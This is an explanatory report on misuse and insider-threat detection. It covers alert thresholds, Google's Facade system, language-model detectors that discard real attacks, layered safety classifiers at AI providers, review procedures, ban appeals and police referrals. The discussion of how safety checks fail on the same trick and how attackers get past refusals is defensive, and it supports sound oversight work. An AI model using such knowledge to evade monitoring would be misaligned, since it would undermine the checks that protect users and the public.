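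Some agencies, including the Department of Energy, seemed to set their polygraph thresholds so that few people failed, though the council's evidence for this was anecdotal. Such a threshold might still deter spies who don't know how lenient it is. But managers may come to treat a pass as proof of loyalty and relax other precautions. An AI provider with a lenient threshold runs the same risk if it takes a lack of alerts as evidence that nobody is misusing its model.

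### A million accounts, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose a provider checks 1,000,000 accounts once a month and 100 of them are doing something seriously harmful. Its classifier has 90% recall, and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert.

| Screening | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check with a 1% false positive rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | about 1,680 hours |
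| One check with a 0.01% false positive rate | 90 | about 100 | 47% | about 32 hours |
| The 1% check, then a second check | 81 | about 500 | 14% | about 97 hours |

With a 1% false positive rate, the provider needs more than ten full-time reviewers, and 99 out of 100 alerts they review will be false alarms. Reviewers who see so many false alarms tend to start closing alerts without reading them properly. A rate of 0.01% would solve the problem, but raising the threshold enough to reach it would also lower recall, so the provider would need a much better classifier.

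A second check is usually easier to get. One with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would keep 81 of the 90 harmful accounts and about 500 of the 9,999 harmless ones. The provider would miss nine more harmful accounts, but the number of alerts would fall from 10,089 to about 581.

This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which may not be true. Many of the harmless accounts that the first check flags will belong to people such as crime novelists, toxicologists and computer security teachers, whose prompts the second check may misclassify for the same reason the first did. A check with a 5% false positive rate across all harmless accounts might have a 30% rate among those the first check flags, which would leave about 3,000 false alerts and precision below 3%.

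The two checks can also make the same errors on harmful accounts. If the first catches only the blatant offenders, the second will probably catch nearly all of them too, so the provider may lose fewer than nine. But the second check in this arrangement cannot recover the careful offenders that the first one missed.

The provider should therefore test the second check on accounts that the first has already flagged, not on a general sample. It also helps if the checks use different evidence. A model that reads prompts and a check on payment and log-in history are less likely to both flag the same novelist by mistake than two models that read the same text.

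### How Google keeps to ten audits a day

Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade to look for insider threats. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system reduces billions of events a year to a list that analysts can read.

Facade starts with an event, such as an employee opening a document, querying a database table or visiting an internal website. It then looks up the employee's context, which is mainly the people they work with but also includes their job type and tenure. It infers who works together from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and cost centres, and ignores meetings marked as private.

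Facade then compares the employee with the people who normally use the resource. It describes a document by who has opened it before and how often, without reading its contents. Neural networks turn the employee's context and the document's history into two lists of numbers, and the distance between the lists is the event's score. A large distance means people with similar colleagues seldom use documents like this one.

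Google has too few known attacks to train such a system on, so it creates artificial suspicious events by mixing up real ones. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a chip design, the training data also pairs Alice with Bob's chip design and labels the pair as suspicious. The system learns how much more or less often each kind of employee uses each kind of resource than chance would predict. Suppose chip designs make up 1% of all document views but 20% of views by hardware engineers, which gives those engineers a ratio of 20. If chip designs make up only 0.01% of views by payroll clerks, the clerks' ratio is 0.01, and a clerk who opens one gets a high score for that event. Because the score depends on this ratio, opening a document isn't suspicious just because few people open it.

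Next, Facade removes high-scoring events when several people with similar colleagues did the same thing at about the same time, because those people probably shared a work reason. For example, a team that joins a new project may open dozens of unfamiliar files in a week. At strict thresholds, this filter cut false positives more than twentyfold for requests to internal websites and services, but made no noticeable difference for documents. The filter relies on the assumption that recruiting or hacking several employees is much harder than recruiting or hacking one.

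Facade groups each person's events from the past seven days into clusters of similar actions, then adds up the highest score from each cluster. Loading one web page can trigger many almost identical requests, which count roughly once, but different kinds of odd access each add to the total. Analysts then work down a list of people ranked by total score, skipping anyone they audited in the past week.

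To test Facade, fifteen Google employees with an interest in cybersecurity spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as unpublished AI research or plans for new hardware. With ten audits a day, analysts would have found three or four of the fifteen (a recall of 20% to 27%), assuming they recognised every attacker they audited. Simpler ways of combining each person's scores, such as adding them up, needed far more audits to find as many.

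Kantchelian and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.01% for finding attackers and as low as 0.0003% for single events. The first rate is low largely because the budget was ten audits a day, which covers less than 0.01% of the more than 100,000 staff. The second is for the highest-scoring attack event in the trial, which analysts would have reached by checking about three events in every million. Most of the roughly 1,000 attack events scored much lower.

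In a company with 10 million events a day, flagging just 0.0003% of them would produce 30 alerts a day, which can be a fair amount of work. A rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent, would produce 10,000. This is why Google analysts audit people instead of single events.

Precision in the trial was probably low too. Ten audits a day for two weeks is 140 audits, so about one in forty would have found an attacker. The trial also had fifteen attackers at once, which is unusually many. With one real attacker in a fortnight and the same recall, analysts could expect to do 500 to 700 audits for each attacker they found. That may be worthwhile at a company with Google's secrets, but only if audits are discreet and don't harm innocent employees.

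Facade cannot catch someone who steals material they use in their own job, and Kantchelian and colleagues say Google relies on other defences for that. Facade might have flagged Jack Teixeira, a computer technician who read intelligence unrelated to his work, but an engineer who sells designs from their own project would look normal.

An employer could apply much of this method to AI use by comparing the documents that an employee's AI assistant retrieves with those that the employee's colleagues use, without reading the conversations. AI agents are harder to monitor this way because they have no meetings or managers, and Kantchelian and colleagues consider how to describe them an open question. An agent working for one employee may also open more files in an hour than the employee would in a month.

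A provider usually doesn't know an account holder's colleagues, so it can't make Facade's central comparison. Grouping alerts by account and ranking the accounts would still help. But the filter for common events could do harm, because it treats similar behaviour by many people as evidence of innocence. One spammer can easily open a thousand new accounts and send nearly identical prompts from all of them, and that similarity may be the provider's best evidence of abuse.

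### Why published detectors look better than they are

Few companies can test detectors on real attacks by their own staff, so researchers often use artificial data, most commonly the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains log-ins, emails, file transfers and web visits for an imaginary organisation. Detectors tend to do better on it than they would in a real company.

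One reason is that the dataset's innocent employees are too predictable. Its creators generated harmless activity by random sampling under fixed assumptions about behaviour. Real employees change teams, cover for sick colleagues and work odd hours before a deadline. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore expect false positive rates measured on the dataset to be too low. Even so, the published rates are often around 1%, which would be too high to be useful at Google.

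The dataset also contains far too many malicious users to be realistic. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) reports 70 in the 1,000-user version and 99 in the 2,000-user version. If 70 of 1,000 people are malicious, about 87% of the alerts from a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will be correct, but that falls below 1% if only one person in 10,000 is malicious.

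Better simulations give lower scores. Researchers often summarise a detector with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing detectors averaged 0.99 on the CERT dataset but only 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer dataset in which language models play the employees. The CERT data lacks many traces of a modern office, such as chat threads and records from the services that manage staff log-ins.

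The CERT dataset is still useful for studying how a detector responds to short and long attacks, as Beadles and Cain do, but they warn against treating results on artificial data as a guide to performance in a real organisation. Buyers of monitoring software should be suspicious of a vendor who quotes a CERT score but no results from a real workplace. They should also ask for precision and recall at the number of alerts their own staff could review.

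### What happens when language models do the detecting

Language models can read emails, chats and system logs together, which makes them attractive as detectors. Flynt tested ten of them on records from a simulated company over 51 days. About 96% of the records that the models searched for threats were harmless. The models first looked at a period before any attack began, then picked out suspicious employees week by week, then studied each suspect's full history and gave a verdict.

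Eight of the ten models had the same F1 score, 0.80, for their verdicts. Each identified both employees the test counted as threats and wrongly accused one innocent person, giving a precision of two in three and a recall of 100%. But the models differed widely in how many innocent employees they flagged before the attacks. DeepSeek v3.2 flagged one of 48, a false positive rate of 2.1%, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81.3%.

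An F1 score for final verdicts doesn't reflect this difference because it excludes the work needed to reach them. Llama 3.3 70B also sent 41 people for full investigation, while DeepSeek v3.2 sent three, so the two systems would not be equally good if human analysts had to carry out those investigations. Even the better rate, 2.1%, would flag about 21,000 harmless accounts in the example of a million accounts.

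Eight models accused the same innocent person, who was the victim of the attack. A malicious colleague had tricked him by phone, and somebody then logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. The models connected the call to the log-in but still treated the log-in as evidence against him. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because his ordinary sessions had continued that day on his usual device. AI providers face the same problem with stolen accounts, where an alert can correctly flag the activity but lead to a wrong decision about the account's owner.

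Flynt also found that one threshold could not suit every kind of insider. The main system flagged people only after at least two warning signs, which reduces false alarms about slow, deliberate theft. But a third employee in the simulation had left a password in shared code. That single careless act would never reach the threshold, so the system needed a separate scan for it. A monitor of AI use could similarly wait for several weak signs of espionage but alert at once when someone pastes in a live password.

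This was a small test with one invented company, and newer models may do better. A larger simulation from November 2026 raises a different concern, that language models may discard real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company with 26 types of attack and many harmless events that resembled them. When a language model reviewed alerts from other software, it removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks.

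At those rates, the first row of the million-account example would be left with about 1,000 false alerts and between 50 and 62 of the 90 harmful accounts. Some providers would accept this for spam. It would be a terrible trade-off for biological weapons, because one of the discarded accounts might matter more than all the others combined.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to human analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it was very confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the system caught 61% of the attacks, with about six false positives a day. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 detected attacks it judged. In a further set of simulations, it wrongly closed four, and the system caught 57% of the attacks. The system detected only 17% of attacks when they were of types that Canale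 had not used to tune it.

The simulation also makes detection easier than it is in practice, because every system in it keeps complete, well-connected logs. On a set of real log-in records, Canale's detectors found the simulated attackers within the alert budget only once. An organisation that uses a language model to close alerts should start with the least serious ones and have people check a sample of the alerts the model closed.

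### How AI providers layer their checks

AI providers can't run their most careful check on everything. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that read a written policy and reason about whether content breaks it. These models can be slow and expensive to run. A smaller classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can also be more accurate, though someone has to label them first. A common solution is to use a fast classifier to select what the slower model reads.

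OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes this arrangement for biological weapons. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology. A reasoning model then determines whether the answer falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. Separately, automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for accounts to ban.

| Check | Task | Recall | Precision |
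|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Find conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Find dangerous content among them | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI first measured these results for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and used the same checks for GPT-5. They are useful because providers seldom publish precision, but the share of the reasoning model's alerts that are right could differ from 64.7% with real users. OpenAI tested that model on deliberately hard material, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline scientific questions. Harmful content is much rarer in everyday use, which lowers precision, but most everyday questions are easier to judge, which raises it. Nobody can tell from these figures which effect is larger.

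Recall falls with each additional layer that must flag the content. If the two checks' misses were independent, and the fast classifier detected dangerous biology as well as it detected biology in general, together they would catch about 80% of the dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838). By contrast, the model's own training to refuse such requests adds protection, because an attacker has to get past the refusal as well as the checks.

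The model and the classifier should make independent mistakes, because the classifier adds no protection against a trick that fools both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains the model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, or make them less likely to fail on the same prompt. Separate training should help, but two systems that learned from similar examples may still make the same mistakes.

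OpenAI chose to favour recall in its biological checks and accepts that they will sometimes block safe uses. That is reasonable when a false alarm withholds one answer, but it would not be if the false alarm led to a ban or a call to the police. A provider can therefore set several thresholds on the same score: a low one for withholding an answer, a higher one for sending the conversation to a reviewer, and a much higher one for any automatic action against the account.

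A provider can also vary the threshold between accounts. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. Harm is presumably more common in that group, so a larger share of the refusals will be justified. However, if a classifier wrongly marks an account as risky, that account then faces a stricter classifier, which will flag it more often and seem to confirm the first mistake.

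Known images of child sexual abuse need much less judgement, because a hash match is strong evidence. New images need a classifier, which makes more mistakes. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends both kinds of tool to developers, including a Google service that assigns each image a priority for human review.

### Working back from the reviewers' time

Organisations can start from the number of alerts their reviewers can handle, as Facade's designers did. If three reviewers can each judge 20 alerts properly in a day, the system should send them the 60 most serious each day. Organisations often choose a threshold first instead, and then discover how many alerts it produces.

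When alerts are ranked, the quality of the ranking matters more than the exact threshold. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple ranking method on eight sets of security alerts. The method ranks an alert higher if its type is severe or rare, or if many alerts or many different kinds of alert concern the same machine or user within a short time. It ranks an alert lower if it recurs at regular intervals, as automated jobs do. The method needs no training data, and reviewers can see why an alert ranks where it does.

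Uetz and colleagues scored alert rankings by the chance that a randomly chosen true alert is placed above a randomly chosen false one. Their method averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone and 0.5 for random order. That is a large improvement, but most alerts can still be false even when the score is high. In its polygraph example, the National Research Council assumed a test that scored 0.90 on the same kind of measure, and up to 99.5% of the people who failed it were innocent.

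It is more useful to know how many attacks reviewers will find in the time they have than how many a system can detect with no limit on false alarms. In Canale's simulation, a set of simple rules found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. A method that combined weak signals about each person or device, and gave more weight to rare ones, found 49% with only ten false alarms a day.

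In the same simulation, making the company ten times larger while keeping the budget fixed halved the share of attacks that analysts found, because more innocent but unusual activity took up places on the list. A provider that doubles its customers therefore needs more reviewers or a better ranking to maintain its recall.

Employers should also work out how false alerts accumulate over time. Suppose a system checks every employee each working day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If the errors are independent, an innocent employee has about a 22% chance of at least one false alert in a year of 250 working days (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). At a daily rate of 1%, the chance is 92%. In practice the errors will cluster on people with unusual jobs, so a security researcher may trigger an alert every week while some employees never trigger one. The employer can give people with unusual jobs their own baseline,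 but shouldn't exempt them, because a thief would want the unusual access they have.

Reviewers also need a way to learn about cases below the threshold. Checking a few accounts at random won't work for rare harm. In the million-account example with 90% recall, ten harmful accounts remain among about 990,000 unflagged accounts. A reviewer who checked ten of these at random every day would need about 27 years, on average, to find one. It is better to sample just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and to use seeded tests for offenders who score far below it. If accounts just below the threshold are harmful almost as often as those just above it, the organisation has a good argument for hiring another reviewer.

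## Reviewing alerts and deciding what to do

An alert alone doesn't prove wrongdoing, so somebody has to check the facts, consider innocent explanations and choose a response that the evidence supports. Mature insider threat programmes divide this work between several people, because the person who first suspects someone is poorly placed to judge whether the suspicion is right.

### From alert to decision

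Suppose an engineering firm's software raises an alert because an employee's AI assistant opened 300 design files on a Sunday night. An analyst first checks whether the alert is accurate. A scheduled job may have opened the files, or the log may have recorded the wrong account. This check can rule out many false alarms within minutes. The analyst usually doesn't need the employee's name for it, and hiding the name keeps a foreign surname or an old office quarrel from influencing the result.

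If the alert still looks worrying, a second analyst adds context, such as the employee's duties, current projects and earlier alerts. A different person does this because people tend to read ambiguous facts as support for a theory they already hold. Here the second analyst learns that the employee resigned on Friday, which looks suspicious, but also that their team has a deadline on Monday morning, which could explain the activity.

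The case then goes to a small team that includes a lawyer and someone from the personnel department. The lawyer can stop a search the firm has no right to make, or notice that the employee recently reported wrongdoing. Personnel staff may know about a change of duties that the security team never heard about. The employee's manager can supply facts but shouldn't have a vote, because the manager may hold a grudge or have a mistake to hide.

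If the team still can't explain the files, it opens an inquiry. It writes down the question to be answered, in this case whether the files left the firm, and sets a deadline. The investigator reads the relevant conversations and asks the employee for an explanation, unless asking would endanger someone or give a thief time to destroy evidence.

Someone who took no part in the inquiry then decides whether to close the case, pass it to managers for discipline or refer it to the police. Investigators often get credit for finding wrongdoers but seldom for clearing people, so they shouldn't make this decision.

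A forty-person firm can't spare five people for every alert, but it can at least have one person investigate and another decide what to do, with an outside lawyer on call.

### The Commerce Department's security unit

The Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS) was a small security unit in the US Department of Commerce, which has about 47,000 employees. It began in the mid-2000s with the job of protecting the commerce secretary and the department's facilities, and in 2014 the department gave it a role in detecting insider threats. No statute gave it police powers. Its agents were given them by the US Marshals Service to protect the secretary and the department's "critical assets", a term that nobody defined.

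In July 2021, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee called ITMS a "rogue, unaccountable police force" after conducting more than 100 interviews and hearing from over two dozen whistleblowers. They accepted that many of the unit's investigations concerned legitimate threats, but found that it also opened cases without evidence of wrongdoing in order to exaggerate its ability to find security risks. Some employees lost their security clearances over allegations that later reviews largely rejected.

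The unit had searched the department's servers and staff email for signs of foreign influence since at least 2014. It focused on divisions with comparatively high proportions of Asian-American employees. Agents also picked locks, wore face masks and latex gloves for covert searches, and investigated colleagues who questioned whether any of this was legal.

The committee's minority staff wrote that report, and whistleblowers can have grievances. But the department's lawyers reached a similar conclusion about the unit's powers in a separate review, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021). The lawyers interviewed 47 people and recommended abolishing the unit.

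Their figures show how cases pile up when nobody has to close them. ITMS had about 1,945 open cases and 11 criminal investigators, or roughly 177 cases each. Only 54 were full investigations. Most of the others were "intakes", the lowest of the unit's three tiers, and typically involved letters to the secretary passed on for a threat check. The reviewers estimated that only 10% to 15% of the open cases had seen any activity since the start of 2020, and that a third or more might have been idle since 2017 or earlier. They found only two investigations in the unit's history that had led to criminal charges.

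As written, the three tiers resembled the stages of a sound programme. An intake could become an inquiry, and an inquiry could become an investigation if agents found that the matter was not "fictitious, baseless, or improper", fitted the unit's mission and was "solvable". These criteria were easy to meet, and in practice cases could stay open for years.

The unit's agents also had an incentive to look for crimes and to treat breaches of office rules as criminal. They held a job classification with better retirement benefits, which required them to spend at least half their time on criminal investigations. One person directed ITMS for its entire history and, according to several interviewees, tightly controlled its daily work and stopped agents from contacting outsiders without permission.

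### Sherry Chen

In 2012, ITMS began investigating Sherry Chen, a Chinese American hydrologist at the National Weather Service. According to her later lawsuit, as summarised in Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says* (2021), agents interrogated her for seven hours, denied her a lawyer, ignored evidence in her favour and made her draft an incriminating statement. They then referred the case to the FBI, which arrested her. Axios (2021) reports that she was cleared of the espionage-related charges in 2015 but had lost her job.

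The lawsuit called the security office's report on her "maliciously false" and alleged that the office failed to disclose the evidence in her favour, according to Talking Points Memo's *Report Is Coming On ‘Rogue, Unaccountable Police Force’ Within Commerce Department*. The government settled in December 2022, before any verdict on these claims. ACLU's *Sherry Chen v. United States* gives the terms as $550,000 from the department, an annuity valued at $1.25 million over ten years, and a letter acknowledging her accomplishments.

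Chen's case shows the risk of relying on formal separation of duties. ITMS could not dismiss employees, suspend their access to classified information or prosecute them. Managers, the FBI and federal prosecutors made those decisions. But a separate decision-maker offers little protection if the investigator provides the only account of the facts. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, federal prosecutors regularly rejected the unit's referrals because of flaws in how it had gathered evidence. They did not stop Chen's case before her arrest, however.

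The decision-maker should therefore see the original records, the employee's own explanation and a list of facts that point towards innocence. The U.S. Department of Commerce review similarly recommended that no information from the files ITMS left behind should influence a later decision without a legal review and independent corroboration.

The department suspended the unit's criminal investigations in March 2021 and all its other investigations by May, and announced in September that it would close the unit. It kept insider threat detection, which the reviewers thought had a sound legal basis. They recommended moving this work to other offices, under written policies and with oversight from experts in privacy and civil liberties.

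### Matching the response to the evidence

OpenAI describes a similar review path for violent content. Trained staff look at a flagged conversation together with the text around it and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for more detailed review. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

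A provider can choose from several responses. More severe ones should need more evidence, especially if they are hard to reverse.

| Response | Evidence it should need | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or ended conversation | One probable violation | Software |
| Limited access | Repeated violations, or one probable serious violation | Software, with a person available to review complaints |
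| Temporary suspension | Signs of serious harm, or of a stolen account, that make waiting risky | Software or one reviewer, with a prompt second look |
| Ban | A specific broken rule, confirmed in context | A reviewer, or software for near-identical spam |
| Notice to the customer's security team | A specific account and activity that the customer can check | A reviewer |
| Report to the police | Reason to believe that someone may be in real danger | Two trained people, at least one of whom did not start the case |

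A company can accept many mistakes in its mildest responses, because a novelist whose chat is wrongly ended can start another. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT could automatically end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may be able to find out quickly whether a threat was a joke, but an alert could be dangerous for a teenager with an abusive parent.

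Suspending a stolen account is better than banning it, because suspension stops the thief and lets the owner get the account back after proving their identity.

Notifying a business customer makes sense when one employee's behaviour looks suspicious, since banning the customer could cut off a whole hospital over one nurse's account. The provider doesn't need proof of intent before notifying the hospital, because the hospital can check with the nurse's supervisor. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends its flags straight to the customer for this kind of check. The provider should have more than one contact at each customer, in case the person who receives the alert is the suspect.

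Employers have a different set of responses. An employee who pastes client data into an unapproved chatbot probably needs a conversation and a better tool, not an investigation. When several facts point to theft, it is reasonable for the employer to remove access to sensitive files temporarily, provided it describes this as a precaution and keeps paying the employee. An employer should dismiss someone only on evidence it would be willing to show a court, including the employee's response.

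Money can influence these decisions too. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its planned share sale. A sales manager could be tempted to protect a large customer, so the people who decide on bans should not report to the sales department.

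### What appeals reveal about mistaken bans

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many of those appeals succeed.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
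| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The 3.3% success rate for the second half of 2025 is the share of appeals that succeeded. It is not a false positive rate, because that would be calculated over all harmless accounts, and the people who appeal are a small and unusual group.

The 1,700 successful appeals amount to 0.12% of the bans in that half-year. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would have been about 47,000 mistaken bans. The true number could be lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, or higher, because someone wrongly banned from a free account may switch to another company's chatbot instead of appealing.

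Calculating a false positive rate requires both an accurate count of mistaken bans and the number of harmless accounts. If there were 100 million harmless accounts, 47,000 mistaken bans would mean a false positive rate of about 0.05%, not 3.3%.

Anthropic can ban accounts for many reasons, including violations of its usage policy or commercial terms. A ban can be correct even if the user did no harm, for example if they used the service from an unsupported country. If someone steals an account and uses it to send spam, the owner may win an appeal even though Anthropic was right to stop the activity. A rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right, since the second reviewer can make the same mistake as the first.

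In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have started using a less accurate detector, its appeal reviewers may have become more generous, or a single faulty rule could have banned many innocent people at once. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a provider that sees such a jump should check whether the overturned bans have a common cause.

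To measure its mistakes better, a provider could have different reviewers re-examine a random sample of the bans made for each reason. If they found 20 mistakes among 1,000 bans for fraud, the provider could estimate that roughly 1% to 3% of all its fraud bans were wrong, including those nobody had appealed.

### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

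An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it for human review. About a dozen employees read the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits The Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. OpenAI's leadership decided the case did not meet the company's threshold for a report. The attacker then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

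In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She also wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts, with advice from experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. Under the new rules, OpenAI would report the same account.

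OpenAI promised in the letter direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. It had started to revise its criteria months earlier, though it is unclear whether the revised criteria were in place before the shooting. Any provider that loosens its criteria should recheck recent bans under the new ones, because one of those bans may involve a serious case.

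The case also shows that banning a violent person withdraws the provider's help but does nothing else to make them less dangerous. A ban also warns the user, and the provider can lose its best view of what they are planning. When reviewers suspect real violence, whether to ban the user and whether to report them to the police are separate decisions.

Imminence was a poor test for this case. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a fully informed reviewer in June 2025 might have correctly judged that it was not imminent. OpenAI still reports risks that are "imminent and credible", although it now applies the test more flexibly. A provider could instead assess credibility and urgency separately. It would refer credible, urgent threats to the emergency services at once, and credible threats with no date to police specialists who can look into them over several weeks.

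Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to identify the user, take the conversations seriously and find lawful grounds to act.

The criticism of OpenAI has led to a large legal dispute. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province itself sued in September (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

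By November there were 41 lawsuits. The plaintiffs say two reviewers considered the attacker a credible threat (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, because California therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

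As therapy shows, a confidential relationship can allow for warnings about danger. But a therapist has usually met the patient and is trained to judge risk, while an AI provider's reviewer may have only the text and little time.

### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That exceeds the 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests it received from governments in the previous half-year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI says its reports are helping to disrupt violent plans.

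*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without these details, 200 referrals could be far too many or far too few. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these details.

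As evidence of success, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about a farmer in Brazil accused of telling ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts him in custody by late June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter in which it made the 200 reports.

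The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had raised the idea of violence himself or was answering a question from the chatbot. A provider that reports someone should preserve the whole exchange and, where the law allows, hand over enough of it for the police to understand the context.

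Anthropic also reports users to the police. In October 2026, news emerged that a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, had been arrested after allegedly telling Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. She now faces a second-degree felony charge of making a written threat of violence.

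According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary", and she apparently didn't know that Anthropic's staff could read it. Anthropic followed the steps that critics wanted OpenAI to follow in the Tumbler Ridge case, but outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a shooting or helped turn private anger into a criminal case, because neither her arrest nor the lack of an attack shows what she would have done.

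### How much evidence a police report should need

People who favour a low threshold for reporting users to the police argue that the police may know things a provider can't find out, such as that the user owns guns or that a school has already complained about threats. A conversation that looks ambiguous to the provider's reviewer might alarm an officer who visited the user's address last month. They also argue that the harm from a missed threat could be extreme and permanent, while an innocent person who is reported may suffer nothing worse than an awkward visit.

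Supporters of a high threshold reply that far more people write about violence than commit it, so most of the extra reports would concern people who were never going to act. Some of those people could lose their jobs, face armed officers at the door or spend weeks in custody. Restoring someone's account after a successful appeal would not undo an arrest. Reports may also reach police forces that persecute dissidents or treat suicidal thoughts as a crime. Too many weak reports could also make the serious ones harder to spot.

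A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the probability that the user is dangerous, B the harm that a report would prevent on average if so, and C the harm that it would cause if not. Reporting does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 99 times as large as C, a 1% chance of danger justifies a report. But if that estimate of B assumes that the police always prevent the attack, and they actually succeed one time in ten, B falls to a tenth of the estimate and the threshold rises to about 9%. The threshold rises further if C includes the harm to people who stop seeking help because they fear a report.

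So the right threshold depends heavily on what the police do with the information, and providers have barely begun to publish this. They could ask police forces for the outcome of each report and publish how many led to no action, help for the user, an arrest or a conviction. Until then, a moderately low threshold seems reasonable for threats to kill, because a reviewer can rarely establish more than a modest probability of danger from text alone. The threshold should be much higher for lesser crimes.

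A good procedure can reduce the harm from either choice. Two trained reviewers should read the conversation separately, and if they disagree, someone who knows the user's country should help decide. Senior managers may overrule a recommendation to contact the police, but they should record their reasons. A reviewer who still believes lives are at risk should be able to take the case to a designated person outside that chain of command. Investigators at ITMS acted on too little evidence and had nobody to restrain them, whereas the concerns of OpenAI's reviewers went no further than the company's leadership.

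An intermediary could also help, as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children does with child abuse material. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079, most of them for images that matched known abuse material. A similar body for threats of violence could compare reports from several providers and find the right local officers. It would need strict rules on deletion, or it could end up with thousands of idle files on innocent people, as ITMS did.

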